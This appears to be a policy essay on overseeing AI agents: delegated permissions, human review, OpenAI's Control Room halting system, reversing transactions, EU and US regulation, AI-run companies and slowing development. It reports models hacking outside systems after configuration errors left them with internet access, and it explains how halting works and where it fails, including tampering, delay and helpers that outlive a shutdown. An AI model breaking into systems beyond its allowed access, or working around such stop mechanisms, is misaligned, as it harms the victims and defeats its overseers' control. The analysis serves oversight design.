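Tomašev and colleagues propose giving agents standing permissions for routine tasks that are easy to reverse. Permission for a high-stakes task would last only as long as the task and might require a person's approval. An agent that delegates part of its work would pass on only the permissions needed for that part. For example, a purchasing agent could let a helper read steel quotes without letting it spend money.

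Many companies already restrict what their agents can do. One company's agent, for example, can investigate faults but can't change anything. Such limits can fail because of ordinary mistakes. In August, Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had hacked another organisation's system after an outside tester's configuration error left the model with internet access, according to Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). Anthropic's models had broken into real systems after a similar error.

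Narrow permissions also make an agent less useful. Reid and colleagues report that many agents never get beyond the experimental stage, because risk assessors won't approve a system whose possible actions they can't list. Companies usually respond by restricting the agent until the assessors can list what it might do. This slows delegation, an effect that arguments about competition tend to leave out. A company under enough pressure could still overrule its assessors.

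Requiring human approval only for irreversible actions would make the workload manageable. Among the tool calls Anthropic studied, 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, 1,000 agents taking a total of 60,000 actions an hour would produce about 480 irreversible ones, well within the 1,200 that twenty reviewers can check. But someone has to recognise these actions beforehand, which is easy for a large payment but much harder when an agent gradually stops ordering from the last local steel mill, because no single purchasing decision closes the mill. The reviewers also have to pay attention, which approval fatigue makes doubtful even with a short queue.

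### Stopping agents

OpenAI's *Control Room* is a recent example of a system for halting AI jobs. The company says it can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to halt a job. According to *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, AI monitors examine the reasoning and actions of models in training and send Control Room the number of any job that should stop. The next time that job requests output from a model, Control Room refuses. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay, which comes from temporarily stored permissions. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, all connected jobs lose access to their models until it works again.

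An agent that acts every ten seconds could take about three more actions in the 35 seconds it takes to stop a job. But those 35 seconds begin only once a person or monitor has decided to stop it. UK AISI took three days to notice its agents' attacks and less than an hour to stop them, so faster detection would have helped much more than faster halting.

Cutting off a model also wouldn't stop an ordinary program it had already started on another computer. Even within one company, an agent's helpers can keep running after the agent has stopped. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend passing every shutdown order down to the helpers and giving each a time limit in case the order doesn't arrive.

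Control Room covers OpenAI's frontier research, and OpenAI says it has separate arrangements for the models its customers use. Halting those is a harder decision because other companies depend on them. It is worth halting if the probability $p$ that an alarm is real, multiplied by the harm $H$ that halting would prevent, exceeds the cost $C$ of halting:

$$p > \frac{C}{H}$$

The owner of an AI agent has much less reason to use its off switch once many businesses depend on the agent, even if the switch still works. Suppose halting the agent would prevent $100 million of harm if an alarm is real. If halting only stops a research job and costs $100,000, it is worth doing when the chance that the alarm is real exceeds 0.1%. If 1,000 manufacturers rely on the agent and each would lose $50,000, halting costs $50 million, and the chance has to exceed 50%.

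A developer can reduce the disruption from shutting down an AI agent by suspending service only for the affected customers or by restoring an earlier version. Customers can reduce it by keeping staff who could take over, though each saves money by not doing so. Agents from many different organisations on the open internet have no common off switch, because nobody has the authority to shut them all down.

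### Undoing what agents have done

Reid and colleagues give the example of a company that authorises an agent to spend up to $20,000 on computer hardware. During several days of negotiation, a manager realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and changes it. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes the deal under the old limit. The company can't simply cancel, because the seller may already have shipped the goods.

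Checking the agent's authority again before the final step would have prevented this. The marketplace could also allow a cooling-off period, during which either side can cancel. If steel prices typically move by 1% in a day, the right to cancel for a day is worth about 0.4% of the order, or $400 on an order of $100,000, and sellers will charge for it. If only one company insisted on a cooling-off period, it would pay more than its rivals. If the marketplace required one for everyone, no company would be at a disadvantage within it, but deals made elsewhere would become more attractive.

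Tomašev and colleagues would let the system automatically reassign a task when an agent fails if people can easily undo the task, but would require it to stop or call a person if the damage would be hard to reverse. The cancelled trades after the Flash Crash show that transactions can be reversed in a market with central records. For general agents, these rules are still mostly proposals, and they can't undo slower changes such as the loss of trained buyers.

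### The EU's duty of human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to stop it, understand its limits and stay alert to automation bias. The Act also requires companies that use such a system to choose overseers with the necessary training and authority.

However, it covers few of the agents in this scenario. *Regulating AI Agents* explains that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. A system is high-risk if it is part of certain regulated products or if its intended use falls into one of eight areas, which include education and the administration of justice but not buying steel.

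The EU has also postponed the duties for high-risk systems from August 2026, the original date for most of them, to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. If the capacity to run agents keeps growing 4.6-fold a year, it will grow more than sevenfold during the shorter delay of sixteen months. No company has had to comply with the duties yet, so there is no evidence on whether they work.

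*Regulating AI Agents* argues that the oversight rules are a poor fit for agents, because companies use agents so that people don't have to supervise them closely. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* proposes that people set an agent's goals and limits in advance, along with when it should ask for help, then inspect the results and revise the instructions. The paper says this could arguably satisfy Article 14. Its main example is a research leader whose agent handles dozens of emails an hour. Instead of approving every reply, she can tell it what is confidential and which messages it must leave to her.

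*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* also identifies several ways this can go wrong. The leader may give the wrong instructions, the system may turn them into the wrong limits, the agent may break those limits, or the leader may miss the problem afterwards. The tests on Mythos 5 give some support to advance rules, since an explicit prohibition prevented most of its attacks.

Enforcement may be difficult too. National authorities and the EU's AI Office share responsibility for it, and *Regulating AI Agents* warns that governments struggle to provide the expertise needed to oversee agents.

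### Liability and companies run by AI

Holding someone liable for the damage an agent causes could encourage more careful supervision without requiring a regulator to inspect every company. But Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Count AIs* that the law must identify who acted before it can assign liability. In their fictional example, a household asks an agent to improve its internet connection. The agent creates seventeen copies, which consult other companies' agents. Three months later, the FBI arrives because somebody's agent has used a defence contractor's network.

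One proposal distinguishes "thin" identity, which links an action to a responsible human, from "thick" identity, which tells AI agents apart by their lasting goals. It would address both through an "A-corp", a company that humans own but AI runs. An A-corp could hold property, make contracts and be sued. Each of its legally recognised actions would carry a secure digital certificate, so courts could trace the action to the company and its owners.

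The A-corp's AI managers would need its money and computing power to pursue whatever goals they had. Arbel and colleagues expect this to make the managers obey the law, because paying damages would reduce those resources. The incentive stops working when the possible damage exceeds what the company owns. Suppose spending $2,000 would remove a 1% chance of causing $1 million in damage. The expected damage is $10,000, so the precaution is worthwhile for society. But an A-corp with only $100,000 can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is $1,000 and it saves money by taking the risk. Requiring A-corps to carry insurance or hold a minimum level of assets could help. The human owners might also have to pay if they could reasonably have prevented the harm.

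*How to Count AIs* itself considers the objection that A-corps could lead to gradual disempowerment. The objection is fairly strong. Davidson's argument that people would keep their wealth is much easier to make if agents can't accumulate property, but A-corps would let AI managers control property. Arbel and colleagues also expect competition to leave only the A-corps that guard their resources and pursue consistent goals. Christiano worried about a similar kind of selection because the goals that survive it may not be good for people.

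However, the profits would legally belong to people, and identifying the owners would make the profits easier to tax. The owners' control would depend largely on whether they could replace the AI managers and withdraw the money in practice. If they couldn't, they would resemble Kulveit's king, who legally owns things but has little say over them.

Liability also requires someone who has suffered a loss and can sue. It fits the defence contractor case, but it helps much less when a trade slowly loses its human buyers, because each company has only made a lawful decision about its own staff.

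### American laws and bills

In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating California's AI safety law, SB 53, by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI denied. Fortune (2026) reported that the case could become the law's first test and expose the company to millions of dollars in fines. Until a court or regulator enforces such a law, it is hard to know how much it adds to companies' own promises. For instance, OpenAI's pledge to halt development at a certain level of risk is voluntary, although EU law requires developers of the most advanced models to have a safety policy (Fortune, July 2026).

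By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, but none had become law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet*, a comparison published by Transformer that month, all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, while leaving stronger state laws in place.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models cause unintended harm to outsiders. It could also limit how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months. Representative Lieu's office also mentions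 efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill.

These proposals mainly concern developers and dangerous models. They could help prevent an active loss of control, or give people time to prepare for a more capable system. They would probably not affect a manufacturer that let its last purchasing staff leave while using an approved model.

### Slowing down development

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must slow their progress so that work on the risks can catch up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published that November, outlines legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside AI companies and limits on the speed of development. One proposal is to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still considers a general pause infeasible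 and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

Anthropic has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or at most about 7% of a six-week delay. The company's smaller experiments and other developers' work continue during such a pause. A mandatory wait for all the leading developers could have a larger effect, but they would have to agree on what counts as a much stronger model, and someone would have to check compliance.

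The proposals have drawn opposite criticisms. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects to letting AI companies regulate themselves. Karpf points out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. A leading company could benefit from rules that it already follows and that smaller rivals can't afford. That is a good reason for someone else to write and enforce the rules, even if the rules themselves are sound.

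In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that states should be free to pass stronger laws and that following a safety law shouldn't protect a company from liability. Mowshowitz is more sceptical of Anthropic's strategy of staying near the front of AI development so that rivals copy its safety practices, because the strategy also encourages them to build more powerful AI. Amodei acknowledges this tension.

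Releasing new models more slowly would give people more time to learn the weaknesses of one model before the next arrives. But companies could keep handing work to the models they already have. If they let more agents buy steel, for example, without training people to take over from them, human control of the economy could weaken even while the models stayed the same.
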